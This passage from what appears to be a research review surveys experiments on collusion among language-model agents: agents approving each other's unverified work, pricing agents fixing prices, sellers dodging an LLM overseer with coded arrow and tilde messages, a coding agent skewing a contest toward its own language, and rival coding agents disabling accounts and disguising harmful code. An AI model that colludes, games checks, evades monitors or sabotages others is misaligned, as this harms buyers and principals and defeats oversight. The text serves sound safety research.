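| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent interrupts collusion because collusion takes two, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer never did at first, but often learned to when the reward continued. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs colluded within five episodes, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

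A fresh agent and an experienced one are the same model with different memories, so a cooperation score measured on fresh agents would be the same for both. Yet without a reward, the fresh agent never colluded, while the experienced one often continued to. Their different histories can explain this, whereas a fixed disposition can't. In a small follow-up with GPT, agents remembered only their last five episodes, and collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

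Disposition may still affect how easily a model starts and stops colluding. Among pairs that went on to collude, DeepSeek pairs took about 3 episodes to do so twice, GPT pairs about 6, and Gemini pairs nearly 7. GPT also responded much more than the other models to the message naming the violation. To measure these differences, a tester would first have to let agents work together under a reward.

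The agent's own history matters more than its bond with a particular partner. When Cahyono told experienced GPT agents that their partner was new, they accepted its work just as often as agents who hadn't been told. In another follow-up, GPT agents had just accepted unverified work in 50 of 60 verdicts when an auditor asked them whether the partner's complete record had arrived. A truthful "no" lost the partner 10 points, but none of the agents lied. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong, the agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

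The students in Stavanger also colluded more with experience, but Johnsen and Kvaløy attributed this to a growing bond between partners. Cahyono's agents seem instead to have learned that a summary is good enough, and they applied this to new partners too. The Q-learning sellers' high prices, by contrast, mostly disappeared with an unfamiliar rival. The partner still had some influence on Cahyono's agents. After the reward silently stopped, Gemini agents accepted all of a familiar partner's work but only 56% of a newcomer's.

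These results are better evidence of how long collusion lasts than of willingness to harm outsiders. The agents were breaking a rule they could not follow, and most of the work they accepted was probably sound. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete records and planted faults in one agent's work, experienced agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. How long collusion lasts also varies with the task. In a small test with database searches instead of code, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 when GPT pairs were told that the reward had stopped.

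### Harm that nobody intends

A team can also harm outsiders without any member doing a favor or waiving a rule for a partner. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the unsafe behavior they observed to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm than it would alone.

One experiment compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one manager and eight programmers. Both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Among 100 test patients, that budget pays for treating only 14, but 28 had sepsis. A program that stays within budget therefore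 misses at least half of them.

Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender for a site whose most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

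To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of it. For the recommender they account for only 16%, which is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result well but the recommender result poorly. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that these behaviors caused the difference, because the researchers observed them and didn't assign them.

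The researchers did assign the remedies, and those results support the same explanation. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, which group chats and mutual review did not reliably do. The responsible programmer was another copy of the same model, so it is very unlikely that the team was aiming for the harmful outcome.

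In the sepsis teams, agents saw problems and left them alone because the problems lay outside their own tasks. This is almost the opposite of the failure on FavorBench, where agents did damage by going beyond their own tasks. Choudhury and colleagues eliminated favours there by telling GPT agents to make only the changes their own task needed. An agent that sticks strictly to its own task won't do harmful favours, but it may not protect outsiders either.

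An earlier study by an overlapping group, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found something closer to joint conduct. In its simulated consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns about a client's request. The others ignored them, stopped sending them emails, and went ahead with the final proposal without them. A cartel might treat a reluctant member the same way. But the agents who carried on had narrow jobs, such as financial projections, and may have seen the objectors only as unhelpful colleagues. The ethical gap between teams and single agents also depended on the model. It was large with Claude Opus 4.1, nearly vanished in two of three settings with Opus 4.5, and did not appear consistently in OpenAI's models.

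Groups of agents can also fail their users by cooperating too little. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent often produced worse results than using one coordinator for everyone. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work and requests that never got through, none of which involves agents siding with each other.

Joint intent does occur outside markets. In *Colosseum*, most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude at their team's expense when two agents had a private channel, even without being prompted to collude. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also coordinated without authorisation during tests meant to keep them independent (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Cooperative AI Foundation).

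Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of failure by making one agent responsible for the outsiders and giving it the authority to act. If the harm stops, it probably happened because no agent was responsible for preventing it. If that agent sees the harm and covers for the others, the agents are more likely to be colluding.

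## Agents that cooperate against the people they represent

When sellers' agents fix prices, the firms that deployed them make more money. But agents can also collude against the people they represent. Two lawyers might settle a case early because neither wants to prepare for a trial, and each client then gets less than a harder-working lawyer would have won.

### A quick deal between two delegates

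Suppose a supplier and a buyer each send an agent to negotiate delivery speed and payment timing. Fast delivery is worth $80,000 to the buyer and costs the supplier $20,000. Early payment is worth $80,000 to the supplier and costs the buyer $20,000. If the agents find out what each side cares about most, they can exchange fast delivery for early payment, which leaves each principal $60,000 ahead. If they split the difference on both points, each principal gets half the benefit at half the cost and ends up only $30,000 ahead.

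Two agents might need twenty messages to find the better exchange but only two to split the difference. If they get credit for every deal they close, they are better off splitting the difference. Both agents save effort, while each principal loses $30,000 and probably doesn't notice because the contract looks fair.

When agents collude against the people they represent, the people harmed are the ones who wrote the agents' instructions. Unlike the people who could control the agents in a cartel, who profit from the collusion, they have a strong reason to stop it. They can change what they reward, read the agents' messages or use a different agent, but they have difficulty finding out about the collusion.

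If price is the only issue, a quick deal can't hurt both principals, because one gains what the other loses. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $900 for a bicycle and its owner would accept as little as $500. A buyer's agent that accepts an opening price of $880 saves its principal $20, when the midpoint of $700 would have saved $200. The owner's agent has done its job well. The buyer's agent colluded only if it got something out of the deal, and otherwise it negotiated poorly.

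An agent that searches hard for mutual gains and an agent that gives way easily can both score well in a prisoner's dilemma, so a cooperation score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Tirole's supervisor and worker

The economist Jean Tirole modelled collusion against an employer in 1986. In his model, as described in Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), a worker's output depends on effort and on conditions, which may be good or bad. The worker knows both, but the employer sees only the output. The employer can hire a supervisor, who never sees the effort but sometimes obtains proof of the conditions. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

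To illustrate what the proof is worth with invented numbers, suppose good conditions add $500 to output, and effort that adds *a* dollars of output costs the worker *a*²/2,000 dollars in fatigue. The most efficient effort adds $1,000 and costs the worker $500, so the employer has to pay at least $500 for it in bad conditions. In good conditions, the worker could reach the same output with effort that adds only $500 and costs $125. If the worker then claimed that conditions were bad, they would collect $500 and gain $375 after subtracting the cost of fatigue. Without a supervisor, the employer must therefore pay a $375 bonus in good conditions to get full effort.

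If the supervisor proves that conditions are good, the employer doesn't need to pay the bonus. The worker would therefore pay the supervisor up to $375 to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. In the model, the two can make a binding side deal that the employer can't see, and the worker knows what proof the supervisor has, so they behave like a single player who maximises their combined income.

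The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least $375 for each proof of good conditions, an amount the worker can't profitably outbid. If such proof turns up 40% of the time, a $375 reward averages $150, and the employer can lower the supervisor's base salary by that amount. A supervisor who is indifferent to risk will accept the lower salary, so preventing collusion costs the employer nothing. A risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay for accepting an uncertain income.

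The employer can also reduce the worker's gain from hiding the proof by asking for less effort in bad conditions. If the target falls from $1,000 to $800, that gain falls from $375 to $275, while the value of the output minus the worker's fatigue drops by only $20 in bad conditions. So the threat of collusion can make a firm less productive even if nobody pays a bribe.

An earlier working paper, Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), includes a case that looks more like one AI agent checking another's code. An engineer samples a worker's pieces for faults, while the employer sees only that the pieces arrived. The engineer can always report fewer faults than there were. If the engineer and the worker can also secretly pay each other, the employer learns nothing from the reports, however much it pays, and might as well not hire the engineer.

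Colluding agents usually exchange favours rather than money. A foreman who covers for the workers gets a calm workshop, and an official who is lenient with a defence contractor may later get a job there. Tirole argues that people who deal with each other for a long time can more easily make sure favours are returned. This would explain why firms move managers between jobs and hire outside consultants, and why journals keep referees anonymous.

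Rotation may work less well on AI agents. It breaks up the bond between two partners, but Cahyono's agents kept accepting unverified work from partners they had never met. An owner who rotates such agents would also have to erase their memories.

### What AI agents could use instead of bribes

AI agents usually have no money of their own, so they would need some other reason to collude. One possibility is that they trade favours across clients. If the same two agents meet in many negotiations, one can give way in one deal in return for a concession in a later deal, when it represents someone else. The first client gets a worse deal so that the later client can get a better one. To do this, the agents must remember past negotiations and recognise each other.

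If developers reward agents for reaching agreements, the agents on both sides of a negotiation have the same reason to settle and don't need to promise each other anything. In the benchmark from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the client, for instance because the agent revealed the client's limit or accepted terms without the required approval. Training that rewarded every agreement would also have rewarded the ones that breached a duty.

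The third possibility is similarity, since one copy of a model can predict that another will make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). They gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% that supposedly measured how similar the other player was to them. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma (in which the player who claims less money gets a bonus), and two games where the best move depends on what the other player does.

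In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten choices, but the difference between never and always cooperating is too large to be chance.

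The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare. It mostly concerned the model's own payoff, and at high scores up to 96% of the reasoning included the argument that similar players will choose alike. Kundu and colleagues describe this mathematically with a number *b*, the chance that the other player copies any change of move. Suppose both players are cooperating and one considers defecting. It would get *P* if the other copies it and *T* if not, so cooperating is at least as good when *R* ≥ *bP* + (1 − *b*)*T*, or

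$$b\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

This is the grim-trigger threshold with similarity in place of the discount factor, and with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 it is again 0.5. A belief in similarity can therefore produce cooperation in a single round, which otherwise takes repeated play or a contract, even in models whose ordinary one-round scores are near zero.

The belief can rest on weak evidence. The researchers told models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, and random die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on dice or coins. Models also overestimated their similarity. Five models often gave different answers to expert-level exam questions. When they received scores based on how often their answers agreed, they achieved only about 2% of the possible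 gain from cooperation. When they instead judged their similarity by reading one another's answers and reasoning, they achieved about 62%.

### Copies on opposite sides

The players in these games had no clients, and mutual cooperation earned each of them more points. If they had been playing for clients, cooperation would have benefited the clients. Two copies of a model, one representing the supplier and the other the buyer, could use the same reasoning to find the $60,000 exchange, because each could reveal what its client cares about and expect the other to do the same.

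Whether similarity harms the clients therefore depends on the agents' goals. If both have the main goal of closing the deal, each can offer to split the difference and expect the other to agree. They don't have to discuss this, so a client who reads their messages will find nothing suspicious. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties, but their experiments didn't test this.

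It is harder to work out what copies should do when their positions are unequal, because the theory covers only games in which the players' positions are alike. For example, a customer with a valid receipt has a much stronger claim than the shop that refuses a refund. If the two copies representing them look for a policy that is good for both, they might agree on half the refund, although a determined advocate would have won all of it.

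A dishonest opponent could also invent a high similarity score. An agent that believed the score would cooperate while the opponent defected, so even without collusion, its client would get 0 points instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. Choosing a model from a different developer than the opponent's is only a partial safeguard, since most of the similarity scores the researchers measured between different models were above 60%.

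### A truce between three coding agents

In an experiment by Anthropic, agents with conflicting instructions often made peace, and it isn't obvious whether this was good for their principals. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran each group for four hours and repeated this 120 times per model.

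All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

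The agents in every run were copies of one model, so similarity alone evidently didn't make them cooperate. They first had to recognise that the others were also following instructions. Kundu and colleagues' models had a score that drew their attention to the other player, but these agents had to work out for themselves who they were dealing with.

An agent that stops fighting, explains the conflict and asks a human gives the decision back to the people entitled to make it. Most principals would presumably want that, and they can still insist on their choice. Stopping looks disloyal if loyalty means carrying out the instruction, because the agent has not delivered the language its principal asked for. But at most one of the three instructions could succeed, and asking for a program in TypeScript does not authorise an attack on colleagues' accounts. The fight also threatened the program that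 all three principals wanted to use.

The agents' behaviour in several other Mythos 5 runs is harder to defend. They held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents for Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

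A fair contest may still be better for each principal than a fight, because it offers a similar chance of winning without the damage. But the losing agents accepted a test that one side had designed so that it would win, and they treated the result as binding on people who had not agreed to it. They could have proposed the contest to their principals first. In Liu's benchmark, asking the client makes an unauthorised step authorised and takes the agent only one turn.

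Even this was probably not collusion, because the Rust agent was still working for its own principal and the losers gained little except an end to the conflict. But if agents for three rival companies were bidding for one contract, an agreement that two of them would withdraw could be bid rigging, which would harm the customer.

### Delegates that cooperate too little

Principals can also lose out when their agents coordinate badly. *Worse Together* compared separate agents with a single coordinator in 77 scenarios. These cover researchers who share a computing budget, programmers who need their code merged before a deadline, patients who need urgent appointments, and groups that order food or book a trip together. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. For the first two settings, it shows the value achieved as a share of the best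 possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient whose appointment had to move.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

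Much of the shortfall had little to do with the agents' goodwill. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, one user had a special request, and agents nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the message by the time it paid in only about half to two thirds of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

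Some agents, however, may have been too considerate of other patients. When Opus 5 agents failed to get their own urgent patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment. Ordinary caution about changing a full calendar could also explain this. Stricter booking instructions, together with two other rules, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's.

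In the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so restraint towards other agents had a downside here too. The users whose jobs were stopped might reasonably object, even if their jobs mattered less.

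For the same reason, the coordinator's better results don't prove that every principal should prefer a coordinator. A coordinator can raise the total by dropping one researcher's jobs, and that researcher might have done better with a separate agent. In teams of four and eight, separate agents outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead agent that was told to rank jobs by value.

### Disloyalty without an accomplice

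Direct tests of whether AI agents collude against the people they represent are hard to find. The closest benchmarks measure whether an agent stays loyal when the other side pressures it, so the other side is an opponent rather than a possible accomplice.

Clients can lose a great deal without collusion. In Liu's negotiations, a simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gain for its client. When it added one sentence that revealed the client's limit, it obtained nothing, because the scripted opponent offered exactly that limit. The language models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. *Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

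*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) attributes such failures to models' training to help whoever they are talking to. In a negotiation, that person is often the client's opponent. Such training would make a helpful agent a poor representative even if it had nothing to gain from the other side. Li works for a company that sells agents for phone disputes, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

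Of the 13 models tested, nine failed their principal in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, including the principal's own. Instructions and training that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, so making an agent more guarded towards the other side can also make it less useful to its principal.

Clients may not notice any of this. Liu cites trials at Anthropic in which agents traded on employees' behalf. The quality of the model affected the prices the agents got, but the employees didn't notice. A bad deal is also weak evidence of collusion, since a careless agent can produce the same contract as a disloyal one.

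To help tell whether agents are careless or going easy on each other, researchers could have an agent negotiate the supplier's contract with a copy of itself and with an equally skilled agent built on another model, and reward both sides for closing quickly. A careless agent should miss the $60,000 exchange about equally often with either partner. If both clients do worse mainly when copies negotiate with each other, and telling the agents that they are dealing with a copy increases the losses, the agents are probably going easy on each other.

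## Can instructions stop collusion and leave cooperation intact?

Telling agents that they are dealing with a copy can change their behavior without changing the model. A more obvious instruction is not to collude. If agents given that instruction stop colluding but cooperate as much as before in games that harm nobody, a single disposition is a poor explanation for both behaviors. In experiments so far, an instruction not to collude ended high prices in one market, did almost nothing in another and may have raised prices in a third, but none of these experiments also measured harmless cooperation.

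### Patience, rivals and the number of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one model under different conditions. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the drinks market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic sellers, who should care only about the current round, a discount factor of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

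| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | +7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | +2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | +8% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | +21% |
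| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | +3% |

Patience should raise both cooperation and collusion. Grim-trigger strategies can sustain cooperation in the dilemma when the discount factor is above 0.5, and collusion in the drinks market when it is above 0.39. A discount factor of 0.95 is above both thresholds, and a factor of 0 is below both. Telling agents to ignore the future should therefore end collusion, but also cooperation in a repeated dilemma. Fish and colleagues' vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profit hardly changed prices.

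The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It implies that one myopic seller is enough to bring the price down to 1.47, but the mixed pairs averaged 1.62.

Hiding information should also weaken both kinds of cooperation. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+\rho\,(R-P)}$$

In the drinks market, it rises from 0.39 when a rival always notices to 0.56 when the rival notices half the time, and then to 0.87 when the rival notices one time in ten. In the dilemma, the same changes raise it from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.91.

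How much a seller colludes, like how often it cooperates, depends partly on its rival, even though the rival doesn't change the seller's disposition. When a language model was paired with a Q-learner, the language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner kept changing its own, and no run settled within 1,000 rounds.

The percentages for larger markets are misleading because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, but even with five, the lowest price any seller charged in the final round, averaged over runs, was 1.51, about 15% above the competitive price for five.

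### One instruction, different results

Keppo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they charged 1.04.

A price of 1.04 is barely above the cost of 1 and 29% below the competitive price of 1.47, which sellers would have charged if they had only stopped colluding. At 1.04, each seller earns about 22 a round, and either could have earned about 78 by raising its own price to 1.33, whatever the other did. The instruction therefore seems to have suppressed ordinary profit-seeking as well as collusion. However, two myopic GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05 without any such instruction, so this model may undercut too far whenever it stops trying to keep prices high.

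A smaller model did the opposite. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, with 20 runs per condition. Telling the sellers to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, while the collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to 2.07 and lowered the index to 0.01. Judged by the index alone, the instruction worked, but buyers paid more and sellers earned less. The uncertainty ranges for 1.67 and 1.90 overlap slightly, so that rise may be noise, but there is no sign that the price fell. The paper suggests that the extra text made the model less rational, and reports that GPT-5.4 responded better to the same prompts.

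The instruction also failed in a market where firms choose quantities. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, adapted Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which two firms can divide two products between them. They rated collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more each firm specialised in and dominated one product than it would under competition. Without a rule, the average rating over 90 runs was 3.10. With a written rule against collusion and market division, it was 3.02. The rating fell to 1.82 when a program monitored the market and imposed fines starting at 35% of a round's profit.

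Two GPT-5 Mini firms received a higher rating for specialisation with the written rule (3.60) than without it (2.93). The same model had charged almost nothing for its drinks when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude. Perhaps the model associates high prices with price-fixing, but associates making more of whatever it produces cheaply with good management. However, the rule mentioned market division, so this explanation requires that the firms failed to connect the rule to their own conduct. The two experiments also used different prompts, and the specialisation ratings don't measure what buyers lose.

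### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a warning with two interventions that changed the market. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used Fish and colleagues' profit and undercutting prompts. Each condition had seven runs.

| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
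| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. With the warning, prices fell with the profit prompt and rose with the undercutting prompt, moving closer to the competitive level in both cases. If the warning had just made the sellers more aggressive, prices should have fallen with both prompts. Seven runs are too few to put much weight on this.

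The hidden penalty reduced the profit shown to each seller, with no explanation. It grew with the seller's past overcharging and with how high the market price had been over the previous 25 rounds. By Garra's formula, two sellers who held a price of 1.73 would each eventually lose about 52 of their 312 profit per round, leaving 260. That is still more than the 223 they would each earn by competing. A cartel that knew the formula would earn the most by charging about 1.65, which would leave each member about 269.

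Yet the sellers ended up charging close to 1.47. Collusion was still profitable, so they can't have calculated that it was unprofitable. They may have noticed their profits shrinking at an unchanged price and tried a lower one.

The third seller drew its prices at random from a narrow range around 1.47. The other two then charged less than the competitive price for a three-seller market. Adding the third seller brought ordinary competition and also a rival that would never follow a price rise, so the result doesn't show which of these changes lowered prices.

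Penalties don't always reduce collusion more than words do. When Cahyono deducted points, without explanation, for accepting unverified work, pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents still colluded in 66% of episodes, compared with 19% when a message named the violation. The message made much less difference to the other two models. A seller can learn by trial and error that a lower price earns more, but an agent that checks code may not be able to work out from a lower reward which rule it has broken.

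Garra measured prices, profits and the language of the sellers' plans, but not cooperation in any other setting. The warning lowered the sellers' prices without obviously changing how they thought about each other. Price wars were mentioned about 38 times per run without an intervention and 36 times with the warning, assuming the totals of 1,610 and 503 come from 42 and 14 runs, as they appear to. With the profit prompt, sellers who had received the warning still wrote about stable, profitable prices and their rival's commitment to them.

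### Pressure and oversight in a double auction

Agrawal and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily one instruction can override another. In their metal market, the competitive price was $90, and sellers could normally message one another.

| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers can message one another | $90.52 |
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Overseer | $86.24 |
| Urgent message from the chief executive | $96.26 |
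| Overseer and urgent message | $96.16 |

In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63 and mixed groups at $89.37. The uncertainty ranges overlap, as do those for trading with and without messages. The urgent message raised the price by $5.74, about twice the difference between the two models.

That message said that management tracked each seller's average trade price and would decommission sellers who failed to keep healthy margins. A seller in that position has a reason to refuse low bids even if every other seller accepts them, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. But another model rated the sellers' private plans as showing strong signs of coordination from the first round. The sellers' total profit was no higher than it was without the urgent message.

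A language model oversaw the sellers by reading their messages. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer gave them its highest collusion rating, their messages were permanently limited to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single arrow or a tilde to suggest where prices should go. One seller's plan to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing" evidently took the rule into account.

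Prices fell with the overseer, but the sellers had also been warned and had lost most of their means of communicating, and the experiment can't separate those two effects. When the sellers also received the chief executive's message, the overseer made almost no difference. Any test of an anti-collusion instruction therefore has to specify what other instructions are in the prompt. Like the pricing experiments, this one gave sellers nothing useful to coordinate on except the price, so it can't show whether the overseer also discouraged harmless cooperation.

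### What a successful instruction would show

An instruction that stops a model from colluding may also make it less cooperative with everyone. An agent that takes "do not collude" to mean "never go along with a rival" would also defect in a dilemma where cooperating harms no one, and might refuse to share information needed for a joint repair. GPT-5-mini's price of 1.04 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

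The instruction might instead stop only conduct that the model recognises as price-fixing. The agent would then still cooperate in harmless games, but it might also keep dividing up products or approving unchecked work.

The agent may also have known the norm against collusion all along. An instruction not to collude contains no information about demand or the harm to buyers, so if one sentence is enough to stop the collusion, the agent must already know what collusion is and roughly how to avoid it. It may have colluded earlier because it thought its task allowed it, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Vending-Bench. Collusion without an instruction would then be better evidence of how the agent interprets its task than of how cooperative it is.

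Training provides the closest thing to a full before-and-after test. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a game like Cahyono's. Before training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the rule against accepting unverified work in the first episode, but gradually stopped following it as it received feedback that its rejections were wrong. The model could therefore apply the rule before it began to collude.

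Luo and colleagues then trained the model with rewards that depended on whether the evidence had arrived. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. In a version where the evidence could be sent, agents that had received it accepted the work 92.0% of the time before training and 92.3% after. Their success at their own tasks also hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%.

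One model can therefore stop approving work improperly while still accepting work that meets the standard, but the researchers trained it to make this distinction by explicitly rewarding correct verdicts on work that came with evidence. Accepting verified work also requires no sacrifice from the agent, unlike cooperating in a dilemma, so the result doesn't show that the model would still make sacrifices for a partner.

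Even if an instruction stopped collusion and left cooperation intact, a cooperative disposition could still make agents more likely to collude when nothing forbids it. A salesperson who readily helps colleagues can obey a ban on price-fixing and still be the first to join a cartel where no ban exists. Stopping collusion with an instruction would show that the disposition isn't enough to produce collusion once someone forbids it, but not whether the cooperation score predicts collusion without a ban.

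### The before-and-after comparison

Researchers could test an instruction's effect by having the same model play two versions of a repeated dilemma, each with and without the instruction. In one version, cooperation harms nobody (*L* = 0). In the other, an outsider loses 3 points for each cooperative move (*L* = 3), and researchers tell the model this in the prompt. Neither version mentions prices. The same model should also sell in the drinks market with and without the instruction.

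| What the instruction does | Cooperation at *L* = 0 | Cooperation at *L* = 3 | Price in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only harmful cooperation | Unchanged | Falls | Falls towards 1.47 |
| Suppresses cooperation in general | Falls | Falls | Falls, perhaps below 1.47 |
| Stops only recognisable price-fixing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls towards 1.47 |

The selective effect is the fall in cooperation at *L* = 3 minus the fall at *L* = 0. For example, if cooperation drops from 70% to 20% when it harms the outsider and from 70% to 60% when it harms nobody, the selective effect is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points. The starting rates also matter, because an agent that cooperates less at *L* = 3 than at *L* = 0 before any prohibition is already taking the outsider into account.

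Researchers could check whether the agent knew the norm by describing its conduct to the same model in a separate conversation and asking whether it counts as collusion. If the model answers yes but behaves that way when nobody forbids it, it has the concept of collusion.

The comparison also needs a control prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length, because extra text alone may have confused the 7-billion-parameter model. The number of games must also be much larger than the number of runs in the pricing experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmless cooperation from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 356 independent games with the instruction and another 356 without it. With only five or ten, they could miss a substantial fall in cooperation.

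## Games that separate prosociality from collusiveness

Comparing a harmless dilemma with one in which cooperation harms an outsider can show that an agent cooperates less to spare the outsider, but not how much harm it will accept. Researchers can measure that by raising the outsider's loss in small steps until the agent stops cooperating. Two agents with the same score in the harmless dilemma may stop at very different levels of loss.

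### Weights on the partner and the outsider

Suppose an agent counts its own points in full, weights its partner's points by *a*, and weights the outsider's by *b*. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the outsider loses *L* for each cooperative move. The agent knows that its partner has already cooperated.

If the agent cooperates too, both players get 3 and the outsider loses 2*L*, which is worth 3 + 3*a* − 2*bL* to the agent. If it defects, it gets 5, the partner gets 0 and the outsider loses only *L*, which is worth 5 − *bL*. The agent therefore cooperates when

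$$3a-2>bL$$

If *b* is positive, the agent stops when *L* reaches (3*a* − 2)/*b*.

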